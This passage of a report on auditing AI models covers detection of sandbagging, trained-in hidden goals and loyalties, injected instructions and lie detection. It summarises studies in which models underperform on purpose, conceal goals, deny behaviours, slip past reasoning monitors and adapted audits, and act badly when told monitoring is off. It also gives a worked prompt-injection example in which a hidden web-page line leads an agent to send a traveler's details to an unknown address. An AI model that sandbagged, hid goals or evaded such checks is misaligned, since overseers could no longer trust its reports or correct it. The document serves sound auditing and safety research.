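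An auditor can detect smaller gaps by comparing the answers question by question. Suppose a model gets 30 of 200 questions right only in the casual version and 12 right only in the formal version, with the same result in both versions for the other 158. The two scores differ by 9 percentage points. If wording made no difference, each of the 42 mismatches would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would happen less than 1% of the time.

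Even then, the auditor would know only that the wording mattered. The formal version might be harder to understand. The auditor can check this by giving the same pairs to several unrelated models, since a gap that appears in all of them probably comes from the questions.

Wording can also affect how well a model answers for reasons unrelated to testing. *Model organisms of sandbagging in the wild* describes an experiment with medical questions paraphrased to imply that the user had bad intentions. The model scored lower on these than on control paraphrases, even after the researchers excluded refusals and answers that put ethics ahead of medical advice. Nobody had told the model to underperform. If an auditor's formal questions happened to sound more sinister than the casual ones, the auditor could mistake this effect for a response to being tested.

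Free-text answers add another source of error because they have to be graded, usually by another language model. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined a safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute and found that borderline answers could pass in one run and fail in an identical one. The tool didn't set the grader's temperature, so the provider used its default of 1.0. Such random errors make a real gap harder to see. A grader that scored formal-sounding answers higher would be worse, because it could create or hide a gap. The auditor can reduce that risk by showing the grader the same neutral version of the question for both answers.

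A reliable gap doesn't show why the model underperformed. *Why did my model do that* discusses a test of OpenAI's o3 in which the prompt stated that a model scoring above 50% wouldn't be deployed. A deliberately low score could mean that the model was trying to get itself deployed, or that it took the statement as a hint that the user wanted a low score. In the second case, the model would be sandbagging out of obedience, which calls for a different response from the auditor.

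### Detectors that recognize the model instead

Another approach is to train a classifier to distinguish honest from deceptive text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained such classifiers, known as probes, on text embeddings and tested them on sandbagging. When the answers came from a mixture of models, the probes detected 89% of the sandbagging (95% confidence interval 82% to 94%). When the honest and sandbagging answers came from the same model, they detected 2% (interval 0% to 8%).

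The probes had learned to recognize which model wrote an answer. If most of the sandbagging answers in a test come from one model and most of the honest ones from another, a classifier can score well by picking up the first model's phrasing. The researchers confirmed this by giving the probes honest answers from two models, which the probes still separated with high accuracy.

An outside auditor could easily make the same mistake. If the auditor collected sandbagging answers from a small open model, because it is cheap to run and follows instructions well, and honest answers from a commercial model, a detector trained on them could clear the commercial model every time because its answers sound like the honest examples. Cacioli's experiments and the comparison of formal and casual questions avoid this problem because they compare a model with itself. They would no longer do so if a gateway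 or provider switched models between the two sets of requests.

The same paper found a similar problem with monitoring, in which a second model reads the answers and rates how suspicious they are. The ratings had a correlation of −0.66 with correctness, which therefore accounted for about 44% of their variation. A monitor like this would tend to give high suspicion ratings to an honest model that didn't know much. To find out whether the monitor can detect sandbagging at all, an auditor would have to compare its ratings of deliberate and genuine mistakes on questions of similar difficulty.

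The researchers recommend testing every detector on answers from a single model, controlling for correctness, and comparing honest answers with other honest answers. An outside auditor can do some of this with a commercial model by collecting two sets of normal answers and a third set with instructions to underperform. A useful detector should flag the third set and find no difference between the first two. The check isn't conclusive, because the model may ignore the instructions, as Qwen and Phi did, and the normal answers may already contain the sandbagging the auditor is looking for.

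## How sandbagging tests did against models trained to sandbag

A model underperforms when it does worse than it can, but *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that an auditor may not know how well it can do. Researchers can get around this by training a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, then using the password to measure its real ability. People who don't know the password can then try to detect the sandbagging.

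The most thorough trial of this kind came from the AI Security Institute in December 2025 (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team built models, and a blue team tried to tell which ones were sandbagging.

### The auditing game

Each team had three or four people. For the final game, the red team built five models and chose the tests the models would take. The blue team received the models and their scores, and had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It also had a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, that it knew to be honest. It wasn't allowed to compare the five models with each other, because a real evaluator often has only one model to examine.

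Both sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, started as Llama-3.3-70B, an open model much larger than Llama-3.1-8B. Cedar imitated the smaller model on almost every subject, while Oak imitated it only on a set of hacking challenges, in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden string. The rules required a sandbagger to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with its password than without it.

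The other three models were benign decoys. Maple sometimes switched into Greek, Chinese or Arabic while reasoning, and Baobab overused double negatives. Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had 80 more, during which it could also train the models. To win, it had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each benign model no more than 50%. It also needed the referee to rate the evidence for every accusation at least 4 out of 7 for legibility.

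| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly without training access and two with it. Without that access, it flagged all three benign models and reported that Cedar, which was sandbagging, was the only model anyone should deploy. It gave Yew, a copy of the model it had been told was honest, the highest probability of sandbagging. Its one correct verdict, on Oak, was partly luck, because it was most suspicious of Oak's answers to a set of reasoning puzzles (92%), where Oak was not sandbagging, and less suspicious of its hacking (75%), where it was.

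Tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right 19% of the time, so the game doesn't show that the methods were worse than guessing. Five models are also far too few to estimate recall or a false-positive rate. Taylor and colleagues think the blue team probably exaggerated the probabilities it gave to meet the thresholds for winning.

### Why transcripts and prompts misled the blue team

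The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts because its mistakes resembled a weaker model's genuine mistakes. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar gave a wrong total, with muddled working much like that of Llama-3.1-8B. It got the total right when given the password.

The benign models also behaved in ways that looked suspicious. An automated transcript reader treated Baobab's score of 49.9% on difficult science questions as a possible sign that the model was aiming for 50%, even though the honest reference model had scored only 30%. Yew kept repeating commands that had already failed. The blue team had expected every suspect to be more capable than the reference model, so a model that was simply weak appeared to be sandbagging.

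Varying the prompt worked no better. To bring out ability a sandbagger might be hiding, the blue team tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses that should have made no difference to an honest model. Cedar improved less than Yew and the reference model did. Different benign models also responded to different prompts, so the reference model was a poor guide to how much a benign model could improve. The only useful lead was Oak's 8-point gain on the hacking challenges.

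Asking the models directly didn't help either, since the sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more often than the benign models did. A later experiment in *Did you lie?* (2026) suggests that a confession would have been weak evidence anyway. Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, which the red team used to make both sandbaggers, falsely answered yes to 3 of 11 questions about such behavior. One of them was whether it had been trained to sandbag on hacking tasks when it had tools, which is what Oak did.

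The blue team didn't try most of the output-based tests described earlier, but Cedar would probably have passed several of them. It underperformed however a question was worded, so comparing formal and casual versions should show no gap. Its pattern of right and wrong answers would also resemble a genuinely weaker model's, so person-fit statistics would have little to detect. An accurate estimate of Cedar's ability from before it was trained to sandbag would have exposed it, if the auditor had one.

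The same methods had done much better in a practice game against simpler models. In 40 person-hours, the blue team correctly judged four of five models. It caught a sandbagger called Tarun by reading its code, which contained mistakes such as rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two. Tarun had been trained on examples written by a model told to make plausible mistakes, and some of these mistakes were plainly deliberate. The team's only error was missing Beren, a sandbagger trained on the real mistakes of weaker models. The benign models in this game showed no unusual behavior that could raise suspicion.

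### What internal probes added

In the first phase, the blue team also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). The team trained them on examples in which a model played an honest or dishonest character. Probe scores were clearly higher for Cedar than for the honest reference model across many tests, and were the best evidence against Cedar at that stage. But the blue team couldn't establish what the probes had learned to recognize, so it gave the scores little weight.

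The blue team had reason to be cautious about the probes. Double negatives set them off on Baobab and Oak. Maple's probe scores looked high only because the blue team had compared them with a small sample of ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger sample. The probes failed altogether on Oak, scoring it no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password.

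Earlier results from the institute had looked better. In a 2025 research update, Bloom and Cooney report an experiment in which researchers prompted Llama-3.3-70B to do badly on the same hacking challenges. Probes separated sandbagging from honest attempts with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.74 for a second model that read the transcripts. But the experiment had only 17 sandbagging transcripts, and probes did worse on models that the researchers had trained to sandbag.

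A probe can also learn to detect the training instead of the sandbagging. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that perfectly separated a sandbagging model from its original version. But it also flagged at least 99% of examples from models that had gone through similar training without learning to sandbag.

### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

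The blue team got its best results from training the suspect models. For each test, it trained the suspect model many times on a single transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving a problem, then kept the version that scored highest. Cedar's scores rose sharply, generally most on the tests where it had been sandbagging most.

The blue team ran out of time before it could train Oak on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points. They think this would have persuaded the blue team that Oak was sandbagging. But Oak's password raises its score by only 13 points, so an auditor who treated the whole gain as hidden ability would have greatly overestimated the sandbagging.

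One demonstration also raised benign models' scores. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, as did the reference model on some of the reasoning puzzles. On tic-tac-toe, most models reached almost 100% because their opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration.

A developer can train the model before a safety evaluation and get a more accurate score, whether the model was sandbagging or had never learned to use its full ability in that format. Detecting sandbagging is harder because the auditor has to tell these two cases apart. In a commentary on the game, Taylor and Bloom acknowledge that the two cases are structurally the same in a password-locked model, since in both some change to the prompt makes the model do better. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus on removing sandbagging for now, while research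 on detection continues.

Training a model to stop sandbagging also has limits. Training Oak on other tests did not improve its hacking score, so the demonstrations have to come from the task on which the model is sandbagging. They may also have to match the conditions under which it sandbags. Soopal and colleagues trained a small model to fail math problems only when the prompt contained a marker announcing an external audit. They then trained it on 50 correct solutions without the marker, and its accuracy with the marker stayed close to zero.

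For many tasks, nobody can write a perfect demonstration, so Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues used weaker models as teachers in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026). Training on the weaker models' answers stopped the sandbagging, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, then recovered the rest of the performance. Reinforcement learning alone usually taught the model to exploit flaws in the grading. The combination worked only if the model couldn't tell training from real use. Otherwise, it could do well in training and go back to sandbagging afterwards.

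A model that improves after training may still be inclined to sandbag. In *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, training restored the performance of models that a system prompt had told to sandbag, but only by making them worse at following system prompts. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* predicts that sandbagging will be easy to train away in some domains but offers little hope of preventing it in others.

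### When the model adapts to the test

A detector that catches one sandbagging model may miss another trained to evade it. Soopal and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with their math-failing models. Their text-based audit compared answers given with and without the marker, using features of the text but not whether the answers were correct. It separated the two sets of answers from the first version with an AUC of 0.978. After two rounds of adaptation, the AUC fell to 0.560, close to chance, although the marker still lowered accuracy by 40 points or more. They then repeated the training eight times. Seven of the resulting models still sandbagged, and the audit missed all seven.

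This result is a serious problem for any test that relies on how an answer reads. It is less of a problem for tests that compare accuracy. The adapted model scored 42.5% without the marker and 2.5% with it, so an auditor who knew about the marker could have caught it from its scores alone. But in practice an auditor wouldn't know what triggers the sandbagging.

In another part of the study, eight other models lost between 40 and 84.5 points when the marker appeared with one system prompt. With a much shorter system prompt, the same marker changed their scores by no more than 10 points, so an auditor who used that prompt would have missed the trigger and concluded that the models were honest.

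The researchers adapted their models only to the text audit. They used one small model and one kind of math problem, with a single run on a second model as a check. They didn't test C³, which compares answers to reworded questions, though they consider it the strongest current black-box detector. They also assume an opponent who retrains a model specifically to beat the audit, which fits a dishonest developer well but may not fit a model that learned to sandbag by accident.

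### How far trained sandbaggers represent real ones

Both studies trained the underperformance directly into the models, so neither Cedar nor Oak had to work out when or how to fail. Taylor and Bloom argue that a real sandbagger would probably have to reason about this, and that the reasoning could reveal the sandbagging. They also doubt that Cedar and Oak represent themselves as sandbagging. A model that did might respond more clearly to direct questions and internal probes. The red team had built a model, Willow, that was more likely to represent itself this way, but it wasn't ready in time for the game.

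The same argument makes the success of training less reassuring. A model that sandbags in pursuit of a goal might resist attempts to bring out its ability, but a password-locked model has no such goal. The game's results may therefore understate how well reading transcripts works and overstate how well training works.

Other research confirms that how a model acquires a behavior affects how easily researchers can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in military discussions. They matched the models for how often the quirk appeared, but tools that examine a model's internals found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. Their most realistic method, which built the quirk into the model's original training data, often made the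 quirk harder to find.

But crude training doesn't always make detection easier. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained published model organisms by a gentler method that preserved more of their general ability. One internal tool improved most on the models that had regained the most ability. Neither study involved sandbagging, and both were mainly about tools that examine a model's internals. However, the contrast between Tarun and Cedar suggests that the same problem affects anyone reading transcripts.

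Evidence from models not trained to sandbag is scarce. Bloom and Cooney describe a search through 2,700 records of the institute's tests from early 2025. A monitoring model flagged 12 records for possible sandbagging, and human reviewers judged all 12 to be false alarms. The monitor had caught 84% of planted cases, but the models in those cases had been prompted to leave notes about their strategy. If the monitor was equally good at catching real sandbagging that models wrote about openly, such sandbagging is unlikely to have occurred in more than about 1 in 750 records. The search provides very little evidence about sandbagging that a model never mentions.

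The best evidence that models mention sandbagging in their written reasoning comes from *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, March 2026). Chaudhary gave GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B documents warning that they would lose their abilities if they scored high, then examined 2,419 wrong answers to questions the models could otherwise get right. In 99.3% of cases, the written reasoning showed signs of sandbagging, and the model answered correctly once Chaudhary replaced that reasoning with its reasoning from an ordinary run. In the remaining cases, only one of these was true.

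The second half of that test is weaker than it sounds, because the replacement came from a run in which the model had answered correctly. It would usually contain the right answer, which the model could have copied, so a result of zero was likely whatever had caused the original mistake. A classifier also detected signs of sandbagging in all but a handful of the traces, which is more convincing. But these are older models responding to dramatic threats, and a model that had learned to sandbag in training might do so without writing anything about it. Soopal and colleagues also cite an experiment by Li and Siegel in which models that knew a monitor was reading their reasoning got past it 16% to 36% of the time.

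An auditor with access to the reasoning could still catch many sandbaggers, including some that haven't yet done any harm. On one knowledge test, GPT-4o-mini's reasoning showed an intention to fail on 78% of the questions it could normally answer, but it then answered them correctly. An auditor without access to the reasoning would have seen only those correct answers. When the model did carry out its plan, the wrong answer alone wouldn't have shown that the error was deliberate. In one of Chaudhary's examples, GPT-4o-mini added 385 and 898, wrote that the correct answer was 1283, and then deliberately chose 1265.

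## Looking for injected and trained-in goals

Unlike a sandbagging model, which gives worse answers, a model with a hidden goal may answer well and still serve someone other than the user. The auditor therefore has to look at what the answers favor, which tools the model uses and where it sends data. The auditor also needs to know where the goal came from, because that determines who is responsible. An injected goal is the responsibility of whoever planted the text in a web page, a tool's output or an earlier session, and a trained-in goal is the responsibility of the developer or someone who tampered with the training data.

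Removing the planted text should stop an injected goal but not a trained-in one. But an instruction that the provider secretly adds to every request would look the same to a customer as a trained-in goal, because the customer can't remove either.

### Removing the suspect text

To test whether the invisible line promoting one hotel in the earlier example influenced the model, the auditor saves a copy of everything the model read, since the live page may change, and repeats the request with four versions of the page. The first is the page as found, the second omits the line, the third replaces it with neutral text of the same length, and the fourth restores it. The third version checks whether the model was reacting to the page's length or layout. The fourth checks whether the effect comes back, which it wouldn't if a model update during the test had caused the difference.

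Suppose the model is an agent that can also send email, and the auditor runs each version 20 times in new conversations. These are invented results:

| Version of the page | Suspect hotel ranked first | Traveler's details sent to an unknown address |
|---|---|---|
| As found | 15 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Passage removed | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Neutral text instead | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Passage restored | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

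The hotel came first in 29 of the 40 runs with the passage and 13 of the 40 without it. A standard test for the difference between two proportions gives

z = (29/40 − 13/40) / √(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/40 + 1/40)) ≈ 3.6

where 0.525 is the share of all 80 runs in which the hotel came first. If the passage had no effect, a difference this large would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. The run that first aroused suspicion should not be among the 80, because the auditor chose it for its odd result.

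The emails are rarer but more alarming. If the passage made no difference, the chance that all six would come from the 40 runs containing it is about 1.3%. Even one email would deserve investigation, because an agent has no ordinary reason to send a traveler's details to an address the user never mentioned, whereas a hotel has to come first in some runs. The auditor should therefore compare every tool call and every recipient of data, as well as the answers. Using simulated tools and invented personal details for the reruns is safer because it avoids repeating the leak.

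The recipient may also be a clue to who planted the text, but it isn't proof, since a competitor could put such a line on a hotel's page to discredit the hotel.

Twenty runs per version would miss a subtle effect. The auditor would need about 370 runs with the passage and 370 without it to detect a rise from 33% to 43% in how often the hotel came first, with 80% power at the 5% significance level. The auditor can use surplus hidden tokens to help choose which passage to test.

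A real effect may also be legitimate. If the passage mentions free breakfast, the model may rank the hotel higher because breakfast is useful to the user. The auditor can test this with a version of the passage that keeps the facts and leaves out the instruction. If the hotel still comes first about 70% of the time, the facts are enough to explain the ranking.

Resumed sessions are harder to test because the model may also read encrypted reasoning or stored memories that the auditor can't edit. The auditor can copy the visible conversation into a new session and run the request again. If the unwanted conduct stops, its cause may be in the material that wasn't copied. In a 2026 proof of concept by Panfilov and colleagues, the output contained the unwanted action even though the visible conversation did not show the planted instruction. Auditors therefore have reason to check what a script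 or message actually does, even if nothing in the log looks like an instruction.

### Testing for a trained-in preference

An auditor can test for a trained-in goal by changing who benefits. Suppose the auditor suspects that a model favors one software company. The auditor writes 200 requests that each compare two products, and decides at random which product carries the company's name. If the name made no difference, the model would recommend the company's product about 100 times, and the probability of it doing so at least 120 times or at most 80 times would be less than 1%.

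That would establish a preference for the name, but the model could have picked it up from ordinary text in which the company has a good reputation. Running the same requests on unrelated models would help separate the two explanations. If they all favor the company equally, its reputation is the more likely cause.

This test takes little effort because the auditor already has a company in mind. Finding a hidden goal is much harder when the auditor knows only that the model might have one.

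### The hidden-objectives game

Anthropic tested how well people could solve that problem in a blind auditing game. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. The model did whatever it believed these graders would reward, even if that didn't help the user. They also trained it to conceal this goal.

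Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the goal was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth could use the model only through an API and didn't find it.

One failure by one team is weak evidence about API access, since the teams also differed in skill. Better evidence comes from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), in which Anthropic researchers had AI agents play the same game many times. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. A single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may be too high, because the researchers also used the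 game to develop the agents.

Winning depended on interpretability tools and searches of the training data, and an outside auditor has access to neither. In one successful run, an agent suspected from internal evidence that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by chatting with the model. A customer could have had the same chat just as easily, but would have had no particular reason to ask about water.

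### What automated auditors find through chat

The largest test of automated auditing so far is *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained all 56 models not to confess.

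An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the hidden behavior.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Ordinary chat and Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Ordinary chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |

Petri is an automated auditor that turns short instructions into long probing conversations. Its transcripts lowered the agent's overall success rate because the agent relied on them too much and asked fewer questions of its own. But they helped with some behaviors, such as deferring to mistaken users, which the agent caught in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 of 64 without.

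The best tool, assisted text completion, gives the model raw text to continue, without the formatting that marks a conversation. A second model writes a varied set of these texts. The continuations can reveal information that the model withholds as an assistant. Commercial chat services generally add the formatting themselves, so the 35.5% is the more relevant figure for their customers.

Even with that figure, it is hard to say how reliable an audit would be. All 56 models had a hidden behavior and the agent always made its guesses, so the test could not measure a false-positive rate. If an auditor listed ten suspicions about a model with no hidden behavior, all ten would be wrong. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available today, and a better agent might find more.

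Success also depended heavily on the behavior and how the model had learned it. The agent easily found flattery, which shows up in most conversations, but it rarely identified a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. One tool solved this by having the model write messages from imaginary users. Some of these users said they worked at Anthropic, and when the agent made the same claim, the model became effusive. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

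The average success rate was 22.2% for the hardest group of models, which were trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for this group. Nobody knows whether a real hidden goal in a commercial model would be more like the goals in these models or those in the easier ones.

In AuditBench, tools that read internal activity did worse overall than the best tools that didn't. This seems to contradict the hidden-objectives game, but AuditBench's agents couldn't search the training data, and several of the behaviors were visible in ordinary answers. Agents also sometimes misread the evidence they saw. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

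### Goals with an untested trigger

If a goal affects a model's behavior only under certain conditions, an auditor who never creates those conditions will see only ordinary behavior. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one particular politician. The models did this only with users who already held extreme views that favored the politician, and with those users they did it about 70% of the time. In everyday conversations, they behaved almost identically to the original models.

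The researchers tried five black-box techniques, including direct questions, with 30 attempts each at every level of prior knowledge tested. No technique found the loyalty in any model when the auditor didn't know the politician's name, even if the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger it. Zero successes in 30 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, but the result was zero for every model and technique. When the auditor knew the name but not the trigger, the highest detection rate was 17%.

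An auditor who knew both still needed controls. In conversations designed to set off the loyalty, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no loyalty training, gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for the trained version. Small models may go along with an extreme user. Lamerton and Roger therefore repeated the tests on the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians' names. The model gave loyal-looking answers in 18% of attempts for the politician it was trained to favor and 4% to 8% for the others.

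In principle, an auditor could find such a loyalty by testing every plausible combination of beneficiary and trigger. With 50 possible beneficiaries, 40 triggers and 20 conversations for each pair, this would take 40,000 conversations, and the search would still fail if the right pair wasn't on the list.

A trigger can also be the model's belief that nobody is watching. In *Propensities Please*, researchers told Kimi K2.6, an open model, to pursue sales at any cost, but only when it was confident that no one would find out. A customer then asked about the drawbacks of a subscription. When a memo in the prompt said that monitoring was off, the model hid the company's bad practices in only 11% of runs; suspicion of a trap often kept it from hiding them. An auditor who could only change the prompt would have seen only this rate. After the researchers trained the model on documents that made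 the memo credible, it hid the practices in 90% of runs.

Good behavior in such a test counts against a goal that the model would pursue everywhere, so *Propensities Please* goes slightly too far in treating it as no evidence against a hidden goal. But good behavior reveals very little about a goal that the model pursues only when doing so seems safe. The researchers had to write the goal into Kimi's prompt because none of the 13 open reasoning models they had first examined reliably concealed a goal of its own in this way.

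### Asking the model

The simplest approach is to ask the model whether it has a hidden goal. This can work if the model hasn't learned to deny having one, but a denial is poor evidence that it has none, because models can be trained not to confess. Before AuditBench's models were trained this way, they admitted their behavior in response to about 9% of test prompts if they had learned it from example conversations, and about 51% if they had learned it from documents describing it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the more effective kind of training against confession reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%.

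Admissions can be just as unreliable. *Did you lie?* reports that ordinary Llama-3.3-70B made false admissions 3 times out of 11, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B made them 6 times out of 11. Three other ordinary models, Gemma 3 27B and two sizes of GPT-OSS, made none. An auditor using such questions should first test them on models known to be innocent, preferably ones closely related to the model being audited.

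The study also tested two versions of Llama-3.3-70B with questions about hidden objectives. One was the ordinary model, and the other had been trained to exploit reward models, like the model in Anthropic's game. Both answered yes when asked whether they had a hidden objective, so the answer did not distinguish them. The trained model denied most of the accurate descriptions of its goal and falsely admitted to a secret objective of taking over the world.

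When the researchers asked ordinary Llama-3.3-70B about four of the AuditBench behaviors, it falsely admitted to them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Models that really had such behaviors admitted to them only 1% to 2% of the time after the stronger training. The two studies used different prompts, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an admission from this model could even be evidence that it doesn't have the behavior. Two Qwen models made false admissions in at most 2.5% of their answers, so the problem may be smaller in newer models.

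### Detecting lies

An auditor might instead look for signs that a model's denial is a lie. *Did you lie?* tested four lie detectors on models told to lie and on 13 models trained to lie. It scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Needs | Told to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
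| Probe trained on true and false statements | Internal activity | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | Internal activity | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated yes-or-no questions | Token probabilities | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Second model reading the whole transcript | Reasoning trace | | 0.82 |

The only detector that still worked well on the trained models needs access to the reasoning that commercial providers hide. Its score is also inflated, because the researchers kept only training examples in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning. The result therefore gives an outside auditor little reason to expect success. The method that uses unrelated questions, which is the closest to a black-box test, did no better than chance.

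Training a detector on more lies doesn't solve the problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from 12 kinds of situation in which open models might lie, such as denying an ability or agreeing with a user's mistake, and trained Gemma models to recognize lies. On the kinds of lie used in training, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new kinds, it was only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking Gemma without this training. Detectors trained on other lies were almost useless for detecting sandbagging.

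A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, achieved 0.98 to 0.99 with only a prompt. Models also judged transcripts better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. This is encouraging for an auditor, who can give visible conversations to any strong model. However, the lies came from staged situations, and in some the prompt openly told the model to lie. GPT-5 supplied the labels and changed about a quarter of the original ones, so a high score partly measures agreement between two models.

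EleutherAI, a research group, reached a similar level in a lie-detection contest in July 2026. Its black-box method gave each conversation to a small model, which answered the user's question, listed the claims in the suspect model's reply and judged whether the reply was deceptive. This method had an average AUC of 0.926. Asking the suspect models to evaluate themselves gave 0.513, close to guessing.

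EleutherAI then investigated what information its judge was using. It collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Because the replies were identical, they gave no clue to which denials were false. Three judge models still separated the false denials from the honest ones with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge to estimate which questions Gemma could answer.

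That can help with trivia, because models learn from much the same text, but not with a goal that only the suspect model has. A judge can check a claim about the capital of Honduras against its own knowledge, but not the suspect's claim to have no favorite hotel. A biased recommendation may not contain a false statement. EleutherAI points out that models can also deceive by omission or slanted reporting, which current tests hardly cover.

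### Conduct and intention

The experiments described here can show that a piece of text changes what a model does, or that a preference persists when circumstances change. Different internal states can produce the same output, so we can't tell from these experiments what the model was trying to do.

One model in *Did you lie?* had learned to treat its user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. It used the feminine form when asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. An outside auditor could see that the two answers conflicted, but the denial would be a lie only if the model believed the user was a woman when it answered. The feminine form could instead be a habit from training that involved no such belief. The researchers had the reasoning trace, in which the model wrote that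 it knew the user was female and should deny it.

In a more difficult case, Hopkins and colleagues showed models examples in which a star marked the correct answer, then put a star next to a wrong one. Some models chose the starred answer and justified it with an argument about the subject, without mentioning the star. The visible explanation would be the same whether the model was concealing the star's influence or confabulating, which means making up a plausible reason without access to the real cause of its choice.

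For a trained-in goal, this distinction affects what the model will do next. A model with a narrow habit should repeat it in familiar situations, while one with a general goal may find new ways to pursue it. An auditor can test which one a model has by creating situations unlike those that first raised suspicion. In Anthropic's game, the model also exploited flaws in reward models that it hadn't learned to exploit in training. That is good evidence of a general goal, but it doesn't show that the model intended to deceive anyone.

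An auditor can often act on an injected goal without knowing why the model followed it. The hotel's line might have worked because the model mistook it for the user's request, or because the model had learned to obey any instruction it reads. In either case, removing the line stops the behavior, and the auditor should question whoever put it there.

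## Reasoning that leaves no mark in text, count or time

Many computations can produce the same answer, token count and response time. In the earlier example, 600 tokens of chess replaced 600 tokens of work on the dates. If the dates still came out right, the customer would receive the same records either way, so no test of those records could show whether the chess had occurred.

Information theory uses bits to measure what the customer is missing. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, and 14 bits can single out one of 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possibilities. A reported token count below 16,384 therefore carries at most 14 bits, and usually a little less, because some counts are more likely than others. In the invented request described earlier, with an average of 4,000 hidden tokens and a standard deviation of 1,500, the count carries about 12.6 bits.

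The more predictable a trace's text is, the less information it carries. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token can carry at most 17.6 bits, but most tokens are fairly easy to guess from the ones before. If the average is only one bit, the 2,624-token trace behind the o4-mini record carries 2,624 bits. The token count provides at most 14 of them. A response time measured to a tenth of a second, over a range of 100 seconds, provides at most 10 more, and the 326-token answer perhaps 326. Even if all of these bits were about the trace and none overlapped, the auditor would have about 350, or 13% of the information in the trace.

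Better analysis can't recover the rest. Write r for the trace, m for everything the customer receives, and g(m) for whatever the auditor computes from it. A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that

I(r; g(m)) ≤ I(r; m)

where I is the number of bits that one quantity carries about another. The auditor's method has only m to work with, so two traces that lead to the same m also lead to the same g(m). A stronger AI model might make a better guess about the trace, because it knows more about how such models usually behave. But that knowledge comes from outside the record, and it applies equally to the run with the chess and the run without it.

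An auditor rarely needs the whole trace. Whether a model worked on chess, for example, is a yes-or-no question that one bit of the right information can answer, and a surplus of 6,000 tokens comes close to providing it. The tests fail when the suspected conduct and an innocent explanation would produce the same record. Collecting more fields then helps only if the two would differ in one of the new fields.

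With a written trace, the missing information may still exist, on the provider's servers or in the encrypted block in the customer's own logs.

### What reruns can and can't add

Rerunning the request gives new information only about the model's tendencies. Each rerun draws a new trace from P(r | x), so enough reruns show how often the model behaves in a certain way on that prompt, but not which trace it drew originally.

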